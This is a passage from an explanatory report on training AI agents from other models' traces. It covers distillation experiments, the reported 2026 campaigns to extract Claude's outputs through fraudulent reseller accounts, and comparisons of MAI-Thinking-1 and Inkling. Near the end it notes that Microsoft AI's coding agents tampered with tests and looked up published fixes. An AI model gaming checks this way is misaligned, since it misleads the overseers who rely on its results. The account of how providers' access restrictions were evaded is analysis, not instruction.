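| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 23.3% / 32.1% | 58.3% / 67.2% |
| Teacher checks before the tool runs | 24.5% / 34.6% | 63.6% / 70.0% |

The gains over reinforcement learning alone are only one to two points, and Park and colleagues trained each version only once. The gains are larger on MuSiQue, the test with the longest chains of facts, where the share of questions solved in four attempts rose from 12.4% to 18.8%. Ordinary on-policy distillation did not help as preparation for reinforcement learning in either setting.

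The teacher kept about nine in ten of the student's tokens, and its replacements inside tool calls made up only 0.05% of the text in the search runs and 0.82% in the image runs. But when Park and colleagues blocked those tool-call replacements in the image task, accuracy before reinforcement learning fell from 61.1% to 50.0% on one benchmark, below the 57.9% from ordinary on-policy distillation.

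When mistakes are prevented, the student no longer sees what its bad calls would have led to, which partly brings back the weakness of recorded traces. Park and colleagues rely on the later reinforcement learning to expose the student to those situations, but they did not separately test how well it recovers from mistakes. Their comparison also left out students trained on recorded traces.

### Agents-A1: traces first, corrections afterwards

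The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory combined recorded traces and corrections on much longer tasks. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes its model, Agents-A1, which started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Like that model, Agents-A1 has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them per token.

The laboratory first fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 traces averaging 45,000 tokens each. The total, roughly 4.5 billion tokens, is similar to Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1's students, but each example is about nine times as long. The laboratory collected the search traces by having strong models answer questions by searching the live internet, then removed runs with wrong answers, very short histories or obvious guessing. For machine-learning tasks, the traces record a tree of attempted programs, including failed branches, and a grader's score for each.

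The laboratory then trained specialists for separate fields. The search specialist learned from traces and from reinforcement learning on about 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. This specialist lost reward for repeating searches or continuing too long. The science specialist used only supervised fine-tuning, first on reasoning without tools and then on traces with them. For tool calls, the laboratory reused 64 hard tasks many times.

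In the final stage, the fine-tuned model made its own attempts, and the specialist for each task's field scored them. To save computation, training compared only the tokens to which the specialist gave the highest probabilities. It also gave each field equal weight so fields with many examples wouldn't dominate.

| Benchmark | Original model | After traces | After merging | Best specialist reported |
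|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 61.0 | 74.6 | 75.5 | – |
| SEAL-0 (searches with conflicting results) | 41.4 | 52.3 | 56.4 | 54.1 |
| MLE-Bench-Lite (machine-learning contests) | 24.2 | 39.4 | 43.9 | – |
| FrontierScience-Research | 2.5 | 31.7 | 40.0 | 54.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 47.4 | 41.6 | 47.6 | 50.3 |
| IFBench | 70.2 | 68.7 | 80.6 | 82.0 |

Recorded traces produced nearly all of the improvement on long searches. They account for 13.6 of the 14.5 points gained on BrowseComp, even though that test allows up to 300 turns and compounding errors should lower scores severely. Fine-tuning on the mixed traces had lowered scores on IFBench, which tests instruction following, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The laboratory attributes those losses to a conflict between long reasoning in a single answer and short reasoning between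 tool calls. Merging helped most with instruction following, adding 11.9 points on IFBench, and it reversed the loss on Humanity's Last Exam. The comparison can't isolate the effect of corrections, because the specialists had also received extra training that the fine-tuned model hadn't.

The paper's claim of "trillion-parameter performance" holds on some tests but not others. Agents-A1 beat Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two models with over a trillion parameters, on SEAL-0. It trailed both by about eight points on BrowseComp and by 18 to 20 on the machine-learning contests. On three science benchmarks, Agents-A1 had tools and the larger models didn't, so its lead there is weak evidence about the models themselves. The laboratory gives no training cost or cost per task. Each token should be cheap because so few parameters are in use, but the model still has to reread a very long history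 during a 300-turn search.

### Who can use these methods

A developer with the teacher's weights can run the teacher once over the student's attempt to get the teacher's probabilities for that text. Ma and colleagues run the teacher while the student generates other attempts, and report that this adds almost no waiting time.

A customer of a closed model can't do the same. Some interfaces give probabilities for a few candidate tokens at each step of the model's own answer, but they aren't built to score someone else's text. The customer could send the student's history up to each token and ask what comes next, but that takes one request per token. If a student writes 10,000 tokens in an attempt and the history averages 20,000 tokens, scoring that attempt would take 200 million input tokens, which would cost $250 at GPT-5's launch price. Even if caching cut that by 90%, scoring 30,000 attempts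 would cost $750,000. The student's token also might not be among the few whose probabilities the interface returns, especially when the student has made an unusual mistake.

Open-weight models give developers the access to a teacher that the method needs, but the failure with Qwen3-235B shows that such a teacher can still be a bad match for the student. The method works most reliably when a developer trains specialists from its own model and then merges them back into one.

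Customers of closed models can still buy written corrections, including the teacher's preferred actions, which DAgger requires. Park and colleagues also describe SCoRe, in which the teacher corrects the earliest error in a student's finished attempt and the student trains on the corrected version. Written corrections carry less information per token than the teacher's probabilities, and the customer must pay for the teacher to read the student's history each time.

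A developer can also use another company's model as a teacher at first and its own models afterwards. Before Ma and colleagues trained any specialists, their starting model had learned to follow instructions from answers by gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. Someone copying a closed model could similarly train on purchased traces first, then continue with reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation without access to the closed model.

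## The extraction campaigns reported against Claude in 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and its terms restrict customers from training competing models on Claude's outputs. Twice in 2026 it accused Chinese developers of collecting those outputs anyway, on a far larger scale than in any experiment described so far. Most of the public detail about the campaigns comes from Anthropic, which holds the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used its first disclosure to argue for US limits on chip exports to China.

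### Three developers and 16 million exchanges

Anthropic made the first accusation on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers against a rubric; censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive queries |
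| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; agents that operate a computer; computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding; tool use and orchestration |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. The two large campaigns, by MiniMax and Moonshot, concentrated on agents. Anthropic also says Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, the part of a trace customers don't normally receive.

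DeepSeek instead had Claude score answers in the rubric tasks, so that the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks it very unlikely that DeepSeek connected Claude to a live training run, because DeepSeek's access was spread over so many accounts. It could still have used the scores to train its own grading model. Anthropic believes the rewritten political queries, such as those about dissidents and party leaders, were meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

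Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of the third campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. These claims are specific enough for the companies to contest, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic published its conclusions without the logs.

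The developers got access through resellers, which open large numbers of accounts under false pretences and sell access to them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Its traffic also included requests from unrelated customers, so the accuracy of Anthropic's counts depends partly on how well Anthropic could distinguish those requests from the developers' own.

### MiniMax, from collection to release

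Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, so it could follow the campaign from data collection to the release of the model MiniMax was training. MiniMax first collected Claude's work on coding and tool-use tasks. Before MiniMax released its model, Anthropic released a new Claude model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic does not name the Claude model or the MiniMax model.

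Once a developer has written its tasks and built a harness and a way to check the results, it can quickly switch teachers by sending the same tasks to a different model. It can therefore start collecting data from a new model the day it is released, so a provider that relies on newer models to stay ahead can't count on any delay before collection starts.

After collecting the runs, MiniMax still had to discard the bad ones, train on the rest and test whether its model had improved. The terminal experiments showed that a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student. This may be one reason about half the traffic did not move, since a careful developer would keep the old teacher until it had tested the new one.

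### Alibaba and 28.8 million exchanges

Anthropic made its second accusation in a letter to US senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026), Anthropic presented the letter on 10 June, ahead of a hearing on AI, and blamed operators linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic considered the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

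The campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June, and produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. That is about three-quarters more than the other three developers' combined total. The campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A programmer could easily reach that number with one long run of a coding agent, so the scale becomes obvious only when someone looks at the accounts together.

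The clearest public account of the skills Alibaba wanted covers an earlier period, late 2025, when three US agencies say it used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models at software engineering, customer-service dialogue, and creating images and characters. Only software engineering is mainly a skill for agents, although a customer-service model may also have to look up orders or issue refunds.

The Standard also reports the letter's claim that distillation shortens the time China needs to reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. That is a prediction about how the data will improve Alibaba's models, and the number of exchanges is poor evidence for it, because a developer can collect a great deal of text that does little to improve its models.

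### How much training data is that?

Anthropic counts exchanges, while developers usually measure training data in tokens or traces. Moonshot and MiniMax together had about 16.4 million exchanges, which Lambert roughly converts to 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, contained 20 billion tokens, and he considers ten times that amount very reasonable. On these assumptions, the two companies had enough text to make a meaningful difference to the later stages of training.

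The same conversion puts DeepSeek's data at 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Lambert expects that to have a negligible effect on its next large model, and he suspects that a small team collected the data without much of the company knowing. He is probably right about general ability, but Epoch AI estimates that the students of DeepSeek-R1 trained on only about 4 billion tokens, and they improved a lot at mathematics. A set of this size can matter if a developer uses it for one narrow purpose, such as changing how a model answers political questions. DeepSeek's exchanges may also have been much shorter than Lambert assumes, since a grade takes few tokens.

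The main difficulty with the two larger campaigns is that an agent calls the model many times during one task. If Anthropic counts each request and response as one exchange, a 20-step run adds 20 exchanges to the total. Each request also repeats the history so far, but a developer needs only one copy of it for training.

The earlier cost example, with a 5,000-token prompt and 2,000 tokens added per step, shows how much this matters. If all 16.4 million exchanges came from agent runs of equal length, the totals would be:

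| Calls per run | Number of runs | Tokens Claude reads | Tokens in the finished traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 million | 148 billion | 49 billion |
| 20 | 820,000 | 394 billion | 37 billion |
| 50 | 328,000 | 886 billion | 34 billion |

With 20 calls per run, Claude reads an average of 24,000 tokens per call, near the top of Lambert's range, and the total is close to his 400 billion. But the finished traces contain only 37 billion tokens, less than twice the size of the Olmo 3 set rather than twenty times its size. Some of those tokens are tool results, which developers usually mask during training.

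The number of distinct tasks falls further if the developer runs each one several times. With 20 calls per run and four attempts per task, 16.4 million exchanges cover 205,000 tasks. The tasks may also be similar to each other. Anthropic describes receiving variations on a single prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Raoof and colleagues found that extra runs of the same tasks eventually stop helping.

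(Lambert's estimate could also be too low. He points out that Anthropic did not say whether the developers used its programming interface, its chat application or its coding agent, Claude Code. If an exchange sometimes means a whole conversation in which Claude works through a task, the traces would be much larger. But Anthropic describes the resellers' traffic as running through its interface and other companies' cloud platforms, where counting single requests is the natural choice.)

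Even the lower figures are large compared with those in published work. Agents-A1, the Shanghai laboratory's model, learned to run long searches from about 100,000 traces averaging 45,000 tokens, the same length as in the 20-call example. If Moonshot and MiniMax kept only one run in eight, they would still have had about as many traces. They therefore probably had enough data, and its value depended more on which tasks the companies chose, how they checked the runs, and how well they coped without Claude's full reasoning.

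The developers may not have used all of the exchanges as traces. Anthropic says that they wanted either good answers to train on or "tens of thousands of unique tasks" for reinforcement learning. In the second case, Claude writes the problems and the student learns from its own attempts at them, not from Claude's solutions. Lambert adds that developers often use a strong model to clean and rewrite data they already have, using many tokens to produce a few good ones. Such work can be very useful to a competitor, but it transfers less of Claude's behaviour than copying its actions would.

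The campaigns probably cost little compared with running a large research cluster. At GPT-5's launch price of $10 per million output tokens, generating 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million to $4 million. Claude's prices differ, and repeated input would add to the bill, but even this rough figure helps explain the appeal. Lambert argues that Chinese developers, who have trouble getting enough chips, use other companies' models to rent computing power. They pay as they go, and accessing a forbidden model is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips.

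### What the US agencies add

Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation in February, when it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. DeepSeek's small number of exchanges with Claude is therefore a poor guide to its total use of American models. The White House added its own accusations in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, who argued that companies building on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the resulting models.

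On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies that Anthropic had accused, and extended the accusation to outputs from OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They date the activity back to at least late 2024. For five of the companies, they give these details:

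| Developer | Period | Teachers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | R1 and V3: reasoning, agentic functions, legal work, writing |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Kimi K2 and K3: software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Qwen models: software engineering, customer service, images and characters |
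| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | M2: reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Step 4: coding, agentic functions |

The agencies say that Z.AI, the sixth company, had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched only that June.

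Some of these details don't fit together. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but the models it supposedly used to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, such as V3.2, but GPT-5 also came out after the period they give. The models they list for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, which Moonshot would have needed no false account to use. They also say that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and analyse its own software. That may break Anthropic's rules, but it is a coding agent's normal use, and MiniMax's engineers could do it without training any model on the results.

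The advisory's most important claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' work on AI and more than a supplement to it. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies considered the data worth having, but it doesn't show how much of their models' ability came from that data. Determining that would require comparing the data with everything else that went into the training. After looking at Anthropic's figures in February, Lambert did not think distillation was crucial even to the later stages of training.

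The advisory is also not fully independent confirmation of Anthropic's reports, because the agencies may have relied on some of the same evidence. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities and with other AI companies. The agencies say only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, is different from directing them.

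### What Chinese researchers have published themselves

Reuters found evidence that doesn't depend on American companies or agencies by reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to its findings, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), distillation is moving from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Researchers get answers and code from American models, companies build software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the material for training smaller Chinese models.

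In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's next breakthrough. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before using it to train smaller Qwen models.

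The third paper, from February 2026, is the most closely related to agents. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to coordinate agents.

These papers show that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, trained models on American outputs and said so openly. They don't confirm Anthropic's accusations, because all three used OpenAI's models, and 10,750 examples is a tiny number beside 28.8 million exchanges. Developers in many countries use the same method, which is not in itself illegal. The papers also show why it appeals to developers with little computing power. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can keep the answer to one expensive query and train on it repeatedly without going back to the American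 model.

Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for factories, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. That is consistent with the agencies' cautious wording.

### The replies from China

None of the six companies responded when reporters asked about the advisory, according to The Next Web. Two days after the advisory was published, Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, knew of no public rebuttal of its specific claims from any of them. When Alibaba said that certain American claims have "no basis in fact or law", it was disputing its place on a US list of Chinese military companies, not the accusation about Claude. The companies' silence is weak evidence either way, since a company facing possible sanctions has good reasons to let its government reply.

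In response, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance and told Washington to stop its smears. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-owned Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It had already said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

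The commerce ministry is right that the technique is common, and the agencies themselves call it legitimate. But this doesn't address the false accounts and broken terms of service that Anthropic objects to. Developers need neither to train on a Chinese model whose weights are free to download. Chen and Li's complaint that the agencies provided no evidence is stronger, because the agencies list companies, dates and models but readers can't check the list against the requests.

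Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. The official also said the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

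## MAI-Thinking-1 and Inkling: building with and without other models' traces

Reuters' sources disagreed about whether distillation was the main reason Chinese models narrowed the gap or only one factor. Two American models from mid-2026 allow a partial check. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 to reason without a teacher model. Thinking Machines Lab started Inkling's fine-tuning with text from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model.

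### MAI-Thinking-1: reasoning without a teacher

*MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report on the model, describes pre-training on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed text and code, followed by 3.55 trillion more from a selection of the same material. The company used no text generated by language models and tried to remove any that its sources contained. Reinforcement learning then began from a model with "no prior exposure to reasoning traces". The first prompts told the model to think before answering, in wording from the DeepSeek-R1 paper.

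The company trained three specialist models this way: one for science and mathematics, one for agentic coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. The model attempted each problem up to 128 times, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The length limit started at 8,000 tokens and rose in stages to 128,000.

Microsoft AI built training environments for the coding specialist from pull requests, which are proposed changes to software on the website GitHub. It started with 102 million, kept 4.87 million that were linked to a reported issue, and ended up with 265,617 working environments. Each contained the unrepaired software, along with tests that the model couldn't see. Language models also generated 130,000 tool-use tasks in simulated services such as travel booking.

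Early versions of the specialist made only basic checks on their work. Later versions regularly ran unit tests and usually explored the repository before changing it. Yang and colleagues' student models learned a similar habit from DeepSeek's traces, but the specialist developed it from rewards alone. Microsoft AI illustrates the change with excerpts and gives no counts, so it's hard to say how consistent the habit became.

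The traces Microsoft AI trained on came from its own models. When a run collapsed or a better base model was available, the company fine-tuned a fresh copy on traces from the earlier reinforcement learning and continued training from there. About a million traces were enough for the copy to match the model that had produced them. The company merged the three specialist models in the same way, then finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

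This result supports both sides of the argument about distillation. Microsoft AI did not need another company's traces. But by training on its own traces, a model gained what earlier models had learned over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, without going through those steps itself. Another company's traces might not work as well, since Microsoft AI's student models were closely related to their teachers and could train on the full reasoning.

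### Inkling: a start from Kimi K2.5

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling with open weights on 15 July 2026. It pre-trained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then fine-tuned Inkling on synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5" to "bootstrap" the next stage, reinforcement learning on more than 30 million attempts. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) presents this teacher as a general agentic model.

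Thinking Machines Lab does not disclose how much data it took from outside models, how much of that data came from Kimi, or whether it included agent traces. It says only that the first fine-tuning used a small fraction of the compute. The company's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a disclosure form for the European market, includes a question about which models generated the synthetic data. The company answered "internal models and third party models" without naming any.

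Training on traces can make a large difference even when it uses a small fraction of the compute. A million traces of 10,000 tokens each would total 10 billion tokens, about 0.02% of Inkling's pre-training tokens. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved greatly with fewer than 5 billion.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists results for both Inkling and its teacher. Microsoft AI reports scores on some of the same agent tests:

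| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 73.5% | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repair) | 52.8% | 50.7% | 54.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 46.0% (version 2.0) | 51.3% (version 2.1) | 63.8% (version 2.1) |
| MCP Atlas (tool use) | – | 64.0% | 76.0% |
| Toolathlon Verified (tool use) | – | 33.0% | 45.5% |
| Tau 3 Banking (customer service) | – | 14.2% | 23.7% |
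| BrowseComp (web searches) | – | 74.9% | 77.1% |

Inkling beats Kimi K2.5 on every agent test in the model card, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. Copying Kimi's outputs can't easily explain leads of ten points or more, so most of the extra ability probably came from Inkling's own reinforcement learning and pre-training, or from the teacher models that Thinking Machines Lab does not name. Kimi leads on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, 50.2% to 46.0%.

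Inkling's reasoning also became terser during reinforcement learning, dropping grammatical words while staying readable, so the final model doesn't simply reproduce the style of the traces it started from. But Thinking Machines Lab's published training curve covers reasoning tests such as AIME and GPQA, and doesn't show how good an agent Inkling was before reinforcement learning.

### Why the difference in scores isn't the value of the traces

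Inkling leads MAI-Thinking-1 by 4.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.5 on SWE-bench Pro. Even if those gaps are real, they can't be attributed to Kimi, because the models differ in other ways. Both have just under a trillion parameters, but Inkling uses 41 billion per token and MAI-Thinking-1 uses 35 billion. Inkling also trained on more tokens. Multiplying the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens suggests that Inkling's pre-training took nearly 60% more computation, although some of that went into images and sound.

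The quality of the pre-training data matters too. A preview of Inkling-Small, which uses 12 billion parameters per token, less than a third as many as the full model, scored almost as well on SWE-bench Verified, at 77.4%. Both models went through the same kind of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Thinking Machines Lab attributes the small model's strength to better pre-training data and methods. An improvement large enough to make up for that difference in size could easily hide the effect of training on some of other models' traces, or be mistaken for it.

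The gap on Terminal-Bench is the largest in the table and the hardest to interpret. Microsoft AI had no training environments designed for terminal work, and it ran an older version of the test in a very simple harness without time limits. Thinking Machines Lab used its own coding harness. Sebastian Raschka, who compared Inkling's design with those of similar models, warns that small differences between such set-ups are hard to interpret.

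It is also doubtful that MAI-Thinking-1 was trained without any reasoning traces. Microsoft AI scored web pages with a detector for AI-written text, inspected suspicious sites by hand and excluded the worst. It also excluded Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. But the web data it collected runs to September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. Beren Millidge (2026), an AI researcher at Zyphra, is "moderately sceptical" that anyone could remove all the traces by then, because they had spread all over the internet.

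He is probably right, because even an excellent filter would miss many traces at this scale. Microsoft AI kept about 7.4 billion general English web pages after filtering. If one page in 100,000 still contained a model's worked reasoning, that would be 74,000 examples, far more than the 2,000 traces that Kang and colleagues used. Scattered through trillions of other tokens, they would have much less effect than a concentrated fine-tuning set, but they could still help reinforcement learning find useful ways of reasoning.

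Code is another likely source. It made up 55% of the pre-training mix, and the GitHub material runs to June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI assistants. The GitHub filters that Microsoft AI describes identify the output of build tools by file name, so they would miss a function copied from a chatbot. The company's claim is therefore best understood as saying that it did not deliberately train on reasoning traces, which is still a substantial difference from Inkling.

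### When a start matters most

Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a problem, each attempt either passes or fails, and training compares each result with the average for the group. If all 64 fail, every attempt is exactly average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of *p* and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

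$$1-(1-p)^{64}$$

| Success rate | Average successes in 64 attempts | Chance of at least one | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 6% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 96% | 20 |

When a model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, the developer pays for 64 attempts and usually gets nothing to train on. At a 5% success rate, nearly every group of 64 contains a few successes that training can reinforce. Using another model's traces to raise the rate from 0.1% to 5% would barely change the model's benchmark score, because it would still fail 19 times out of 20, but it could determine whether reinforcement learning works at all.

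Microsoft AI's settings show how a developer can train a model without other models' traces. The system tries each problem 16 times and drops it if no attempt succeeds. It then makes a full set of 128 attempts and keeps the problem only if between 10% and 80% succeed. A problem with a 5% success rate would usually be dropped, so the model has to improve on easier problems first. Microsoft AI had more than five million science and mathematics problems to choose from, but a developer who wants to teach an agent to use unfamiliar engineering software may have no easy tasks to begin with.

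A developer can also let the model try many times and fine-tune it on the rare successes. Millidge says this works perfectly well but wastes some computation. The amount wasted depends on the success rate. At the earlier illustrative price of $0.10 per student run, each success costs $100 at a rate of 0.1% and $2 at 5%. A usable trace from the teacher costs $4, because each run costs $2 and half of them fail. Buying traces is therefore 25 times cheaper when the student's success rate is 0.1%, but twice as expensive when it is 5%. The two options cost the same at a success rate of 2.5%.

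The experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this pattern. Adding a teacher's corrections to reinforcement learning greatly helped their smallest student on household and shopping tasks, where it had almost never succeeded, but hardly helped on search questions, where it already succeeded about one time in ten. However, the household and shopping tasks were much longer, and the teacher's corrections continued throughout training, so the initial success rate may not fully explain the difference.

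Lambert likewise expects borrowed data to help most when a model moves into a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which the American developers are far ahead. A follower could collect problems, buy a frontier model's answers and fine-tune on them before starting its own reinforcement learning. Millidge replies that getting a few initial successes is rarely what holds developers back, and that they spend more effort on building varied environments, writing tests that the model can't cheat and keeping training stable. Microsoft AI's experience supports him. It had to stop its coding agents from looking up the published fix online, searching the repository's history for it and tampering with the tests, and traces from another model wouldn't have solved any of these problems.

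### How much of the catch-up does distillation explain?

The US official made the strongest claim, that distillation mattered more than anything else Chinese developers did. Anthropic made a weaker one in February, writing that these developers' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Both claims rest mainly on the scale of the collection campaigns, which is weak evidence of the campaigns' effect. MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a developer can reach 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified without deliberately training on other models' traces, but it doesn't show that Moonshot or MiniMax could have done so at the same cost. Microsoft AI pre-trained on 8,192 of Nvidia's advanced GB200 chips, and its largest reinforcement-learning job used 4,864 of the newer GB300s. Developers with fewer chips would have had more reason to start from another model's traces.

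Investors at Sequoia Capital make a narrower claim in *America's Open-Model Paradox*. They accept that Chinese developers have strong researchers and base models, but argue that distillation reduces the expensive final work of turning a strong base model into a nearly frontier system. On this view, distillation could supply a small share of a Chinese model's ability and still explain much of its lead over American open models. The scores are consistent with this. On SWE-bench Pro, MAI-Thinking-1 and Inkling score 52.8% and 54.3%, behind Kimi K2.6 at 58.6% and GLM-5.2 at 62.1%. But more practice environments or better reinforcement learning would produce the same ranking. Sequoia also uses the argument to propose that American developers sell the right to train on their models' outputs.

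Lambert and Millidge both think that other models' traces mainly give developers a start. Lambert says developers use the traces in supervised fine-tuning, typically with about a million prompts, and then still have to generate and filter more data before doing extensive reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation contributed more before developers scaled up reinforcement learning. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to Kimi K3, which contradicts the US agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5's data.

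Inkling supports this account, since it overtook its teacher after a start that used little compute. Agents-A1, the Shanghai laboratory's model, is a counterexample on one skill, long web searches, where recorded traces supplied nearly all of its improvement. Its base model could already search fairly well, so the traces did more than produce a first few successes. Whether traces are only a start seems to depend on how good they are and how much reinforcement learning the developer can do afterwards.

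Millidge also argues that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much. American companies pay human experts to write out their reasoning, he says, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Zyphra itself distils other models because this is much cheaper than hiring people. The blog Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, also describes a cut-off as only a temporary setback, but suggests that China's supply of expert data is less ready than Millidge implies. One team there had tried Chinese data suppliers and found the quality poor.

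Interconnected expects independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because Alibaba and other large groups can train on data from their own businesses. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba weakens that distinction because, if it is right, a company with plenty of its own data still wanted Claude's outputs on a very large scale.

Only Epoch AI puts a rough number on the benefit of distillation. Its starting point is that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) combined. The author guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

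Epoch's estimate draws on a few different cases. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached mathematics scores that would otherwise have taken a hundred times or more as much pre-training compute, but on GPQA the saving was only several-fold. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was one of several improvements in its training, so Epoch treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's effect there. The third comparison, between OpenAI's full-size and mini models, uses parameters instead of data or compute. Epoch acknowledges that these measures don't convert neatly into one another.

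A fourfold saving on everything a developer does would shrink a tenfold disadvantage to two and a half. The real effect is probably smaller, because AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and borrowed traces reduce the compute needed for only some of those. Epoch also expects followers to need their own environments and reinforcement learning, so its estimate is compatible with Lambert's view. A good start can save a lot of compute even if most of the final performance comes later. None of these sources provides strong enough evidence that distillation was the main reason for the catch-up.

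### An experiment that would settle it

A developer could measure the value of borrowed traces directly by training copies of one base model in three ways:

1. The first copy is fine-tuned on another company's traces and then goes through reinforcement learning.
2. The second goes straight to reinforcement learning, with extra compute equal to what the first spent on fine-tuning.
3. The third is fine-tuned on an equal number of its own successful traces and then goes through reinforcement learning.

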